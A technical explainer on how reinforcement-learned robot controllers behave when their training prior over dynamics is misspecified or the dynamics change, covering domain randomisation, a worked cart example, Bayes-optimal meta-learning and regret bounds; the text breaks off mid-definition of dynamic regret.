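# How learned controllers behave when their training prior is wrong or the dynamics change at test time

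## What it means to train a controller on a prior

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a machine's sensors many times a second and picks the next command. It learns to do this by trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers do most of the training in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. But a simulator never matches the machine exactly. Its designers do not know the friction of every floor the robot will walk on, and real motors lose strength as the battery drains. Engineers commonly train the controller across many versions of the simulator, each with a somewhat different mass, friction or motor strength, in the hope that the real machine will behave like one of them. Sometimes the machine differs from all of these versions, or changes while the controller is running.

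### Terms

Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, which treats control as a loop of states, actions and rewards. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The state is the car's view of the track, its speed and the time since the start. The action is a direction, a speed and whether to brake. The reward is one for reaching the finish and zero at every other step. A discount factor below one makes later rewards worth less, so finishing sooner is worth more. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards.

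A car with worn tyres slides further than the same car with new tyres under the same braking command. Tyre grip is an environment parameter, one of the quantities that determine how the state responds to an action. Much of the literature calls these parameters "context". In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) write the dynamics as p(s' | s, a, θ), the probability of the next state s' given the state s, the action a and the parameters θ. Their examples of θ are mass, friction, damping, actuator strength and latency.

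For a warehouse robot that will drive on floors of unknown friction, the prior is a distribution over that friction, such as mostly dry concrete with an occasional wet patch. The trainer samples from this distribution, or the designer builds it into the controller as an assumption. An uncertainty set specifies only which values are possible, such as any friction between 0.3 and 0.8, and assigns them no probabilities. The belief is the controller's current distribution over friction, which shifts towards lower values once the wheels have slipped. Roboticists often use "belief" to mean a distribution over states, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) does, but a wrong prior causes harm through the belief over parameters such as friction.

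Domain randomisation turns a prior into a training procedure. At the start of each simulated episode the trainer draws fresh parameters θ from the prior p and lets the policy practise on the result. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives the objective, which is to find the policy that maximises

E over θ ~ p [ E over runs under θ [ Σ γ^t r(t) ] ]

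where γ is the discount factor and r(t) the reward at step t. The inner expectation averages over chance events on one machine and the outer one over machines. A version of the machine that the prior rarely produces therefore has little pull on the policy.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares optimising for an average with two alternatives for linear systems. Certainty equivalence designs the controller as if the best single estimate of the parameters were exact. Robust control designs it for the worst case in an uncertainty set. In one of the paper's examples, the state grows by 5 per cent a step without control, but the estimated growth is 1 per cent and control effort is heavily penalised. The controller that is optimal for the estimate subtracts only about 4.2 per cent of the state each step, so the true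 state keeps growing. Robust control stabilises the system when given a suitable uncertainty set that contains the true value.

Domain randomisation, as *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) describes it, assumes that the prior gives positive probability to the real machine's parameters. The basic procedure does not check this assumption. Some schemes refit the prior to data from the real robot during learning. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) classes these as adaptive and the rest as static or adversarial. Even in an adaptive scheme, a person has to choose the initial distribution. A prior is misspecified when it differs from the distribution met at test time, either in its probabilities or because it leaves out the true parameters.

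### A cart with one unknown number

A very small system shows most of what can go wrong. Let x be a cart's distance from its target, u the command to its motor, and b the motor gain, that is, how far one unit of command moves the cart. The controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, with a gain k that the designer chooses:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t), with u(t) = −k x(t)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (1 − bk) x(t). Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − bk. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so bk must lie between 0 and 2.

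Suppose the designer knows only that b is in [0.5, 1.5]. For any k, the factor is largest in absolute value at an end of the range, and the best worst-case k makes the factors at the two ends equal in size. Setting 1 − 0.5k equal to 1.5k − 1 gives k = 1. The cart then halves its distance to the target in each step at either extreme, and reaches the target in one step if b = 1. For any range of positive b, the same method gives k equal to 2 divided by the sum of the endpoints, and a worst factor equal to their difference divided by their sum.

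If this controller runs on a cart with b = 2.5, the factor becomes −1.5. Each correction goes in the right direction but is 2.5 times as large as needed, so after ten steps the cart is almost 58 times as far from the target as it was at the start.

### Four departures

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by what changes and when. Five things can change: the starting states, the observations that a given state produces, the implementation of the policy (for instance, coarser rounding of its outputs), the transition dynamics, and the reward. The change can occur between training and deployment, during ongoing interaction, or at both times. Mass, friction and motor gain all belong to the transition dynamics. Four kinds of departure within the transition dynamics are worth distinguishing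 because they need different remedies.

Even a prior that contains the true parameters can produce an unstable controller if it weights them wrongly, as might happen when a robot trained mostly on dry floors has to work on wet ones. If the prior puts 99 per cent on b = 0.5 and 1 per cent on b = 1.5, the k that minimises the expected squared distance after one step is 1.89. On a cart with b = 1.5, this k multiplies the distance by −1.83 at each step, so the cart moves further and further away. A longer horizon can prevent this. If the objective averages cost over an endless run, as in the linear problem of Fujinami and colleagues, a single unstable case with positive probability makes the average infinite, so the optimiser has to avoid it. The harm done by a wrong weighting therefore depends partly on the horizon of the training objective.

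Parameters can also be out of range, like b = 2.5 above or a payload heavier than any in training.

A change is structural if no value of the varied parameters can represent it. For example, one dead motor on a four-legged robot is structural if the simulator only scaled the strength of all the motors together. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly distinguish wrong parameter values from wrong models, such as a simulator with rigid links for a robot whose links bend under load. If each command to the cart arrives one step late, then with b = 1 and k = 1 the distance runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats. No constant b can produce this pattern without the delay. If the simulator had also varied latency, the delay would have been an ordinary parameter, so whether a change is structural depends on what the trainer chose to vary.

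In the fourth departure, the dynamics change during the run. They may drift, as when heat and wear alter a motor or a falling battery voltage cuts its maximum torque. They may also jump when a part breaks, or switch back and forth as a robot moves between concrete and grass. If k = 1 and b rises slowly from 1, the cart overshoots more and more before becoming unstable when b passes 2, which leaves time to notice the change. If b jumps to 2.5, the cart becomes unstable without this warning. Old observations become useful again if the earlier dynamics return, but after a lasting change they can mislead a controller that still relies on them.

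Movement alone is not a shift, because the rule that generates it can stay fixed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule, where only a new rule would count as a shift. Similarly, a battery that drains identically in every training episode and in deployment does not depart from the prior.

In the paper's own experiments, on a 30-by-30 grid with learning switched on throughout, which algorithm did better depended on what changed. When the obstacles began to move partway through training, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO scored 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines performance with speed of recovery. When the agent's field of view shifted by one cell instead, DQN scored 0.53 and PPO scored 0.73. These are means over five runs with wide variation, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The reversal still supports the paper's rule that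 a claim of robustness should be limited to the components, timing and changes actually tested.

### The price of a wider range

One way to guard against b = 2.5 is to widen the range to [0.5, 3], which gives k = 2/3.5, or 0.571. The table shows the factor by which each gain multiplies the distance at every step.

| Motor gain b | k = 1, designed for [0.5, 1.5] | k = 0.571, designed for [0.5, 3] |
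|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | −1.50 (diverges) | −0.43 |
| 3 | −2.00 (diverges) | −0.71 |

The wider design keeps the cart stable at b = 2.5 but is slower at b = 1, where it needs six steps to come within one per cent of the target and the narrow design needed one. At b = 1.5 the wider design is faster. It also copes with the one-step delay at b = 1, where the oscillation now shrinks by about a quarter per step, although the range was not widened to handle delays. If the range is stretched to [0.5, 10], however, the worst factor is 0.90, which means the error may shrink by only about 10 per cent per step.

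Learned controllers show both sides of this trade-off. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor had to balance an inverted pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10 per cent. Over 1,000 randomised episodes, a policy trained with fixed parameters averaged a reward of about 440 and one trained with randomised parameters averaged about 643, with large spreads around both. The randomised policy had scored slightly lower during training. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares narrow, intermediate and wide randomisation ranges for humanoid walking. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones.

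In the broadest comparison, Hamed and colleagues trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks at five levels of randomisation, from none to a regime that scaled mass by factors between 0.5 and 1.8. They then tested the trained controllers in simulation, without further learning, on two fixed sets of 15 environments, one near the nominal values and one shifted away from them. The two widest regimes contain the whole shifted set but did not consistently perform best on it, so covering the test parameters did not by itself ensure the best performance. On a task that involves spinning an object with a finger, the narrowest randomisation performed strongly on the shifted set even though every shifted environment lay outside its range. The transfer results come from the best training run for each setting, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical run would succeed.

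The cart example explains only part of this pattern, because its performance suffers only from the compromise built into a single gain. A neural network also has to learn the compromise. Hamed and colleagues point out that broad randomisation makes learning harder and leaves less experience in any one region of the parameters. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) had earlier blamed uniform sampling for policies that were both suboptimal and erratic, and trained more often on the most informative variations instead. Width also carries a penalty in theory, as one of the bounds that Fujinami and colleagues prove on excess cost contains a term proportional to the variance of the training distribution. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only around the uncertainty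 that remains. This is sensible, but it works only for uncertainty that someone can measure before deployment.

### Ways to respond

A fixed gain must compromise because it stays the same however the cart behaves, but a policy with memory can use the cart's past behaviour to adjust its actions. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen and Hu (2021) prove bounds on the loss from training in a randomised simulator and stress the importance of policies that depend on history.

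Researchers have tried four broad responses to a wrong prior or changed dynamics. A cautious controller optimises for bad cases instead of the average, for example by maximising CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of cases. A second kind estimates the parameters of the dynamics from its recent states and actions (system identification) and acts on the result, but if its estimates are confined to the range its prior covers, it cannot identify a true value outside that range. A controller with long memory keeps its weights fixed after deployment, but is trained across many tasks (meta-reinforcement learning) to change its behaviour as its history grows. The last kind keeps updating weights after deployment, in the policy or in a model of the dynamics.

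On the cart, one noiseless step is enough to calculate b as (x(t+1) − x(t))/u(t), and setting k = 1/b then brings the cart to its target in the next step. Estimation is harder in real problems because there is noise, many parameters have to be estimated at once, and the dynamics can change during the estimate.

### Kinds of evidence

A theorem can show that a loss is unavoidable, or that a method keeps it small, for every system that meets the theorem's assumptions. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. For example, Fujinami and colleagues assume that the true system lies within the training distribution with high probability, and leave misspecification as an open problem.

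In simulation, the experimenter can set the true parameters inside or outside the training range, repeat a trial exactly, and compare the controller with an oracle that is given those parameters. But a simulation cannot reproduce effects that its designers left out. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in return when the same policy runs in both. A large reality gap can leave performance intact if the policy tolerates it, and a good score in simulation does not indicate the size of either gap.

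*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained and tested in simulation without randomisation or noise survived 95 per cent of its runs, matching the policies trained with randomisation. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation or noise vibrated violently and fell at once, a failure that only the robot could reveal. But robot trials do not repeat exactly, and the experimenter seldom knows the true parameters, so a fall alone rarely shows which of the four departures caused it.

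## What theory says a wrong prior costs

What a controller with memory infers from its observations depends on its training prior. If training is perfect, the controller treats that prior as true and updates it by Bayes' rule, so it inherits the prior's errors. How much these errors hurt performance depends on how long the controller runs, how it turns beliefs into actions, and above all whether its prior or model can represent the real machine.

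### How training on a prior produces a Bayesian agent

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over parameters θ drawn from the prior p. A network with memory picks each action from the history h of what has happened so far. Among all the simulated runs that begin with h, the parameters follow the distribution

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) · p(h | θ)

which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The average return is therefore highest if, after every history, the network takes the action that does best on average over this belief, including the value of what the action will reveal. A policy that does this is Bayes-optimal for p. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. Outputs that agree with the rule score higher, and training pushes the weights towards them.

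This argument applies to a network that has fully optimised its objective. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close real networks come, using 14 small tasks with known exact solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next observation from a source with unknown parameters, such as a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with new parameters drawn from the prior. The networks were LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that carry a memory from step to step.

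The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal solutions. On the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. On the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be optimal there. When they repeated the training from different random initial weights, the runs differed early on and then converged on the Bayes-optimal behaviour.

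Two agents can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their computations. An optimal coin predictor needs to store only the number of heads and the number of tails so far. If every coin bias is equally likely beforehand, its forecast for heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), or 4/5 if the first three flips are all heads. Such a predictor is a state machine, since each flip moves it from one pair of counts to another and each pair fixes a forecast. One state machine simulates another if some map between their states preserves both the moves and the outputs. The LSTM's memory is a long list of real numbers, so the researchers could only test this approximately. They trained one small network to translate the optimal agent's states into the LSTM's states and another to translate back, then checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs.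 In trained networks the outputs matched closely, and in this sense the two agents share a computational structure. The match between states is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well, since a random recurrent network already retains much of its input.

The evidence for robots is indirect. Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for a walking robot with a dozen unknown parameters, so we can't measure how far a trained controller falls short of it. Researchers can also train for something other than average performance, as in the ambiguity-averse meta-training covered under cautious controllers.

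### Histories that training never covers

Suppose a network is trained to predict coins whose probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and is then tested on a coin with a probability of 0.95. A perfect Bayesian predictor with this prior would raise its forecast towards 0.8 but never above it, however many flips it saw. The trained network may do worse, because it has had very little training on long runs of heads. The new coin gives 20 heads in a row in 36 per cent of episodes, compared with about one in 1,400 episodes during training.

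The problem is worse without noise. If the cart starts at distance 1, the prior confines b to [0.5, 1.5], and the controller sends the command −1, every cart in the prior ends up between −0.5 and 0.5. A cart with b = 2.5 ends up at −1.5. This outcome has probability zero under every parameter value the prior allows, so Bayes' rule would have to divide by zero. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow the belief after such a history to be any distribution, and suggest the original prior as a default. A network has no such default, because no training run contains the history and the network's output there doesn't affect the training objective. Two networks with identical training scores can therefore respond in opposite ways, and Bayes-optimality does not predict how a given network will respond.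 That has to be found by experiment, which the later sections on recurrent and transformer controllers cover.

### How much a slightly wrong prior can cost

Where the prior is only slightly wrong, the loss has a provable limit. Simchowitz and colleagues study bandits with any number of actions. Nature draws the vector μ of average rewards, one per action, from a true prior P. The agent assumes P' instead. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws one candidate μ from its current belief, takes the action that is best for that candidate, observes the reward and updates. Let R(P) be the expected total reward of an agent that assumes the right prior and R(P') that of one that assumes the wrong prior, both facing environments drawn from P. Then

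|R(P) − R(P')| ≤ 2 · H² · TV(P, P') · B

H is the horizon, the number of decisions in an episode. B is an upper limit on the gap between the best and worst average reward in any environment that P can produce. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P' give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical priors to 1 for priors that share no outcomes.

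The proof follows the error through the agent step by step.

1. The difference between the two agents' whole runs, measured in total variation, is at most the sum over steps of the expected difference in how they choose an action.
2. In Thompson sampling, the difference in the choice of action is at most the difference between the two beliefs.
3. A particular history can magnify a small difference between priors into a large difference between beliefs. Averaged over the histories that actually occur, though, the difference between beliefs is at most twice the difference between priors.
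4. Over H steps this adds up to 2 · H · TV, which limits how much the distribution of runs can change. A changed run costs at most B at each of its H steps, hence the second factor of H.

Step 2 needs a condition on the algorithm. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm n-Monte Carlo if, after any history, a difference of δ between two beliefs changes the distribution over actions by at most n · δ. Any method that bases its choice on n samples from its belief meets this condition, and the bound is then multiplied by n. Thompson sampling has n = 1, but n is much larger for methods that look ahead. For a two-step planner that draws k₁ samples per action and k₂ look-ahead samples for each, n is the number of actions times k₁(2k₂ + 3), or 1,380 with six actions and ten samples of each kind. No n works for a rule that always takes a particular action if the prior gives that action any chance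 of being best, because a vanishingly small change in the prior can switch the rule's behaviour completely.

With B = 1 and TV = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 2 out of a possible 10 at H = 10. At H = 100 it is 200 out of a possible 100, so it is uninformative. The bound reaches the largest possible loss at H = 1/(2 · TV), which here is 50 steps, or one second for a robot that receives 50 commands a second.

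The worst-case loss does grow with the square of the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which Thompson sampling loses about H² · TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound. Their construction needs a long horizon, far more actions than steps, and a TV well below 1/H. With H = 100 and TV = 0.0001, for instance, the worst loss lies between roughly 0.5 and 2 out of 100. An ordinary pair of priors may do much less harm than the worst pair.

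However, a meta-trained network approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, which is not n-Monte Carlo, because a tiny change in belief can flip its choice between two almost equally good actions. A shorter argument bounds its loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that a return lies between 0 and H. For any fixed policy, drawing the environments from P' instead of P changes the average return by at most H · TV. Under P', the policy that is optimal for P' does at least as well as any other, including the one that is optimal for P. Under P, it therefore falls short of the optimal policy by at most 2 · H · TV. With TV = 0.01, that is 0.2 out of 10 at H = 10 and 2 out of 100 at H = 100. Much of the sensitivity in the Thompson sampling bound therefore comes from how Thompson sampling acts on its belief. Any shortfall from the optimum for the network's own training prior adds to this bound.

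The proof of Simchowitz and colleagues doesn't use the structure of a bandit, and they extend the result to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), control problems in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Controlling a robot with unknown friction is a POMDP in which friction is a hidden, constant part of the state. The theorem therefore applies to controllers relevant to robotics, but total variation is a poor measure of error for them because it ignores how far apart two parameter values are. If the prior is spread evenly over [0.5, 1.5], then a test on carts that all have b = 1.6 gives TV = 1, and so does a test on carts that all have b = 16. Even a test on carts with b = 1, in the middle of the range, gives TV = 1, because a single value has probability zero under a continuous prior. The bounds are informative for a fleet whose mix of machines differs a little from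 the assumed mix, but usually not for one particular robot.

### A grain of truth, and the time to use it

A much older argument is more optimistic: if the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, however small, enough data will outweigh the rest of the prior. Theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Suppose the prior gives the true parameters a probability of 0.001, and each observation doubles their odds. The odds are about even after ten observations and about a thousand to one in favour of the true parameters after twenty.

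In the previous section, the badly weighted prior gave a fixed gain of 1.89, which made the cart with b = 1.5 diverge. A controller that starts with the same gain but infers b from its first move overshoots the target once, by 1.83 times the starting distance, and reaches it on the next step.

Simchowitz and colleagues object that many tasks end before the data can outweigh a wrong prior. A news site, for example, may get only a handful of recommendations before a new reader leaves. A legged robot may fall first. At 50 commands a second, it collects ten observations in a fifth of a second, which is quick if each one is informative, but a robot standing still gets no information about the grip of the floor. An agent that discounts the future may also stop exploring before it has found the best action, because further exploration no longer raises its expected return. The argument also holds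 only if the prior gives the true value some weight. A prior that stops at 1.5 gives no weight to b = 2.5, so no amount of data can make a strict Bayesian believe that value.

### An estimate that cannot leave its range

The cart's controller now starts with k = 1. After each move, it estimates b from that move as before, clips the estimate to [0.5, 1.5], and sets k to the reciprocal of the result. The table gives the factor by which each step after the first multiplies the distance.

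| True gain b | Fixed k = 1 | Estimate confined to [0.5, 1.5] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −1.50 (diverges) | −0.67 |
| 3.5 | −2.50 (diverges) | −1.33 (diverges) |
| −1 (motor wired backwards) | 2.00 (diverges) | 3.00 (diverges) |

At b = 2.5 the estimate stops at 1.5, the top of its allowed range, and the gain becomes 0.667. The first step moves the cart to 1.5 times its starting distance on the far side, and after that the distance shrinks by a third per step. The controller recovers because 1.5 is closer to the true value than the original guess of 1. At b = 3.5 the same gain gives a factor of −1.33, so the distance grows with each step. The adaptive controller fails from b = 3, twice the top of the range, whereas the fixed gain failed from b = 2. If the motor is wired backwards, adaptation makes things worse, because the nearest allowed estimate is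 0.5, which produces the highest gain in the wrong direction.

A belief over [0.5, 1.5] behaves in much the same way when there is noise. If b is really 2.5, the belief concentrates near 1.5 and narrows as data arrive, even though it is wrong. The prediction errors are a better warning than the belief's width, because the controller predicts that it will land on the target each time and keeps overshooting.

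A structural change can make the estimate wrong even when every parameter is inside its range. The cart with b = 1 and a one-step delay merely oscillated under the fixed gain of 1. The estimator can vary only the motor's strength, so when the delay keeps the first command from having an immediate effect, it estimates a weak motor and doubles the gain. If it keeps the last gain whenever its previous command was zero, the distance runs 1, 1, 0, −2, −2, 2, 6, 4, −8, −16, and the swings keep growing.

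### Optimal for the model, fragile on the machine

Control theorists met this problem long before neural networks. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the optimal way to control a linear system with known parameters, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost from noisy measurements. It combines an optimal state estimator with an optimal feedback gain. If the controller can measure the full state, it needs no estimator, and with a single motor in continuous time it remains stable as long as the true motor gain is more than half the assumed value. John Doyle showed in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) that there is no similar guarantee when the estimator is included, though many engineers had hoped for one.

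His counterexample has two states, one noisy measurement and one motor. The designer can choose the cost function and noise levels so that the feedback gain and the estimator gain both equal 10. The system then becomes unstable as soon as the true motor gain exceeds the assumed one by 1/(10 · 10), or 1 per cent. Higher gains can make this margin arbitrarily small. This is consistent with the bandit bounds, under which performance degrades gradually, because those bounds assume that the loss at each step is bounded, whereas in an unstable loop it keeps growing.

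### When the model family leaves out the truth

Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, analyse a controller that adapts within a slightly wrong family of models. The true system is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where x is now a vector of states, u a vector of commands and w random noise. The matrices A and B are weighted sums of a few basis matrices. On a robot the weights could be physical parameters such as mass and damping, and the basis the way they enter the equations of motion. The learner does not know the weights, and its basis, perhaps estimated beforehand from related machines, is slightly off. Let d be the distance between the space that the learner's basis spans and the true one, with d = 0 for a perfect basis.

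The algorithm works in epochs that double in length. At the end of each epoch it fits the weights by least squares, computes the controller that would be optimal if the fit were exact, and runs this controller with some random noise added to the commands. If the state or the gain grows beyond a set limit, it returns for good to a safe initial controller. Lee and colleagues measure regret, the extra cost over T steps compared with the best controller for the true system. Their bound has the form

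regret ≤ c₀ · log²T + c₁ · √T · log T + c₂ · √d · T

where the constants depend on the system and on the size of the problem.

The middle term comes from exploration. At step t, exploratory noise with variance v adds an amount proportional to v, and the error remaining in the fit adds an amount proportional to 1/(v t). The two balance when v is about 1/√t, and summing 1/√t over T steps gives a total that grows like √T. In some systems, the controller's ordinary commands already provide enough information to estimate the unknown weights. The controller then needs no extra noise, the amount added by the error falls like 1/t, and the total grows only as a power of log T. Earlier work had shown this for systems in which either A or B is known in advance, and Lee and colleagues extend it to other kinds of prior knowledge. The cart with random disturbances is one of these systems, because only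 b is unknown and every correction also provides a measurement of b.

The last term does not go away with more data, because even the best weights for the given basis leave a difference from the true system, and that difference adds the same amount to the regret at every step. The confined cart behaves similarly. At b = 2.5, with random disturbances of variance 1 and a cost equal to the squared distance, its average cost settles at 1.8 a step, against 1 for the controller that knows b, so its regret grows by 0.8 a step for as long as it runs. The algorithm also keeps its exploration noise above a floor set by √d, which adds to the steady cost. The linear term would disappear only if the algorithm adapted the basis as well as the weights.

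For short runs, a slightly wrong basis can still be worth using, because fitting a few weights takes less data than fitting whole matrices. If the constants were equal and the logarithm negligible, the linear term would overtake the √T term at T = 1/d, which is 100 steps for d = 0.01 and 10,000 steps for d = 0.0001. The theorem assumes that d is small and that the initial controller stabilises the true system. The second assumption is strong. On the cart with b = 3.5, a fallback gain of 0.5 gives a factor of −0.75 and stabilises the system, but someone must have found that gain without knowing b.

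These results all assume that the dynamics stay fixed. If the dynamics change, the benchmark for comparison has to change too. The next section covers this measure, called dynamic regret.

### Separating the sources of mismatch

Total variation between priors puts every kind of difference into one number. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, where OOD stands for out-of-distribution, derives bounds that take the difference apart. The agent trains on n tasks drawn from one distribution and then faces tasks drawn from another. Liu bounds the drop in average return from training to test by a sum of three terms. One measures how much the shared weights depend on the particular training tasks, and another how much each adapted policy depends on its own task. The remaining term is

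√(2D) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution to the test distribution, a measure of how different they are. This term does not shrink as n grows, so more tasks from the wrong distribution cannot remove it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. A divergence of 0.01 then allows a drop of about 14, and a divergence of 0.5 allows the whole 100.

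Liu shows that D is at most the divergence between the distributions of starting states plus H + 1 times the largest one-step divergence in the dynamics and rewards. An error in the starting state therefore counts once, while an error in the friction counts at every step. This matches experience with robots better than a single distance between priors does. The result has two weaknesses for control. It compares training return with test return, so a harder test set shows a drop even if the controller is the best possible one for it. D is also infinite whenever training produces something that cannot happen at test, as with two noiseless carts with b = 1 and b = 1.01.

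D is also infinite when the training tasks include everything met at test and much more, which is what domain randomisation aims for. In Liu's separate analysis of this case, adding training tasks unlike the target can make the bound worse, because the total number of tasks grows while the number of relevant ones stays fixed. This is only an upper bound, but it is consistent with Hamed and colleagues' finding that the widest randomisation did not reliably transfer best.

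### Learning the prior from many episodes

Data from the real system might correct a wrong prior before the controller relies on it. Simchowitz and colleagues propose a scheme for an agent that faces many short episodes, each in a new environment drawn from the same unknown prior. The agent explores for the first T episodes, fits a prior to the results, and then runs its Bayesian algorithm with the fitted prior. If the fitted prior is within ε of the true prior in total variation, the earlier bound limits the loss per episode to about H² · ε for Thompson sampling.

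The exploration has to try the same action at least twice within an episode, because a prior describes both how good an action is on average and how much that varies between environments, and a single try per episode shows only the average. With success-or-failure rewards and an independent Beta distribution over each action's success probability, the number of episodes needed grows as the square of the number of actions, up to a logarithm, and as 1/ε². With Gaussian rewards and correlated actions, it grows as the fourth power of the number of actions. At a horizon of H = 10, bringing the bound 2 · H² · ε down to 1 requires ε = 0.005, which makes 1/ε² equal to 40,000 before any constants. Doubling the horizon multiplies that number by 16.

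Simchowitz and colleagues found that the scheme worked in a simulation with six actions, in two correlated groups of three, and ten steps per episode. After 5,000 exploratory episodes, a learner that estimated both the averages and the correlations came close to one given the true prior. A learner that estimated only the averages soon beat the uncorrected wrong prior but levelled off well below the best, because it kept assuming there were no correlations. In robotics, it is rarely practical to run thousands of exploratory episodes, each on a different machine. Simchowitz and colleagues also warn that estimating the prior may be much harder for POMDPs.

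### Fitting the prior to logged data

Offline domain randomisation asks for less. It takes a log of transitions from one real machine, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, fits a distribution over simulator parameters to the log, and trains the controller on that distribution. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, prove when this works. They fit a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ by maximising

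Σᵢ log E over ξ ~ N(m, Σ) [ P(s'ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ξ) ]

where ξ stands for the simulator parameters, the Σᵢ in front is a sum over the logged transitions, and P is the probability the simulator gives to each. The conference version, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, concentrates on the statistical guarantees.

As the log grows, the fitted mean converges to the true parameters and the covariance to zero. Fickinger and colleagues prove this first in probability, meaning that large errors become ever rarer. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as the fitted distribution changes, they can prove that the estimate converges with probability one. Both results need several assumptions:

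- The real machine is one of the simulators in the family, and the logged transitions are independent draws from it.
- Transition probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, and the search covers a bounded region.
- Every distribution in the search gives every logged transition a probability above some fixed minimum (Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough).
- Only the true parameters, with no spread around them, reproduce the machine's transitions exactly.

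The last assumption fails easily. For example, if an arm never lifted anything, you can't tell from its log whether its gripper is weak or strong. Without this assumption, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the log equally well, so the result may be any of them, including some that are badly wrong about heavy loads.

The covariance vanishes because all the data come from one machine. Any spread in the fitted prior describes variation that the machine does not show, so a good fit removes it. In the limit, domain randomisation becomes certainty equivalence, the design that treats one estimate as exact. This is ideal if the estimate is right and the machine never changes, but with limited data the spread can vanish while the mean is still off. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add a bonus for width to DROPO, an existing method of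 this type. On a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the change reduced the error in the estimated masses from 6.19 to 1.44 with 20 logged trajectories, and from 3.35 to 2.28 with 40. The evidence is thin, because the modified method did worse with 40 trajectories than with 20, one of the four fitted spreads came out narrower each time despite the bonus, and the comparison covers only the estimated masses, not a controller trained on them.

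A fitted prior also improves the theoretical bound on the controller's loss. Suppose there are M candidate simulators that the controller can tell apart by trying them. The best known bound on the loss from uniform randomisation, a tightened form of one by Chen and Hu, grows as M³ · log(MH). If the fitted prior puts at least a fixed share of its weight on the true simulator, the bound grows only as M² · log(MH). This is a worst-case bound, which may be far from the loss on a typical robot.

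Fickinger and colleagues also consider a real machine that lies outside the simulator family. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real machine's next state and the one predicted by the fitted mixture of simulators. A controller then loses at most 4 · H² · Δ more on the real machine than in its training environment. For Δ = 0.001, that is 0.4 out of a possible 10 at H = 10, and 40 out of a possible 100 at H = 100. The bound applies to training that redraws the parameters at every step, whereas ordinary domain randomisation keeps them fixed for an episode. Δ also cannot be established from a log, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, and a machine can match the simulator on every logged transition but differ completely in a state it has not visited.

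## What theory says changing dynamics cost

Old data can mislead a controller after the dynamics change, so much of the theory is about how much past data to keep and how much performance suffers when a controller keeps too much or too little.

### Comparing with a moving optimum

Suppose the cart's motor gain b switches back and forth between 0.5 and 2.5. The best single choice for the controller's own gain is k = 2/3, which shrinks the distance by only a third per step. A learner that settles on this k has no static regret, because static regret compares it with the best fixed policy. A controller that knew b at every moment would do much better, reaching the target in one step. Dynamic regret uses that stronger comparison. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

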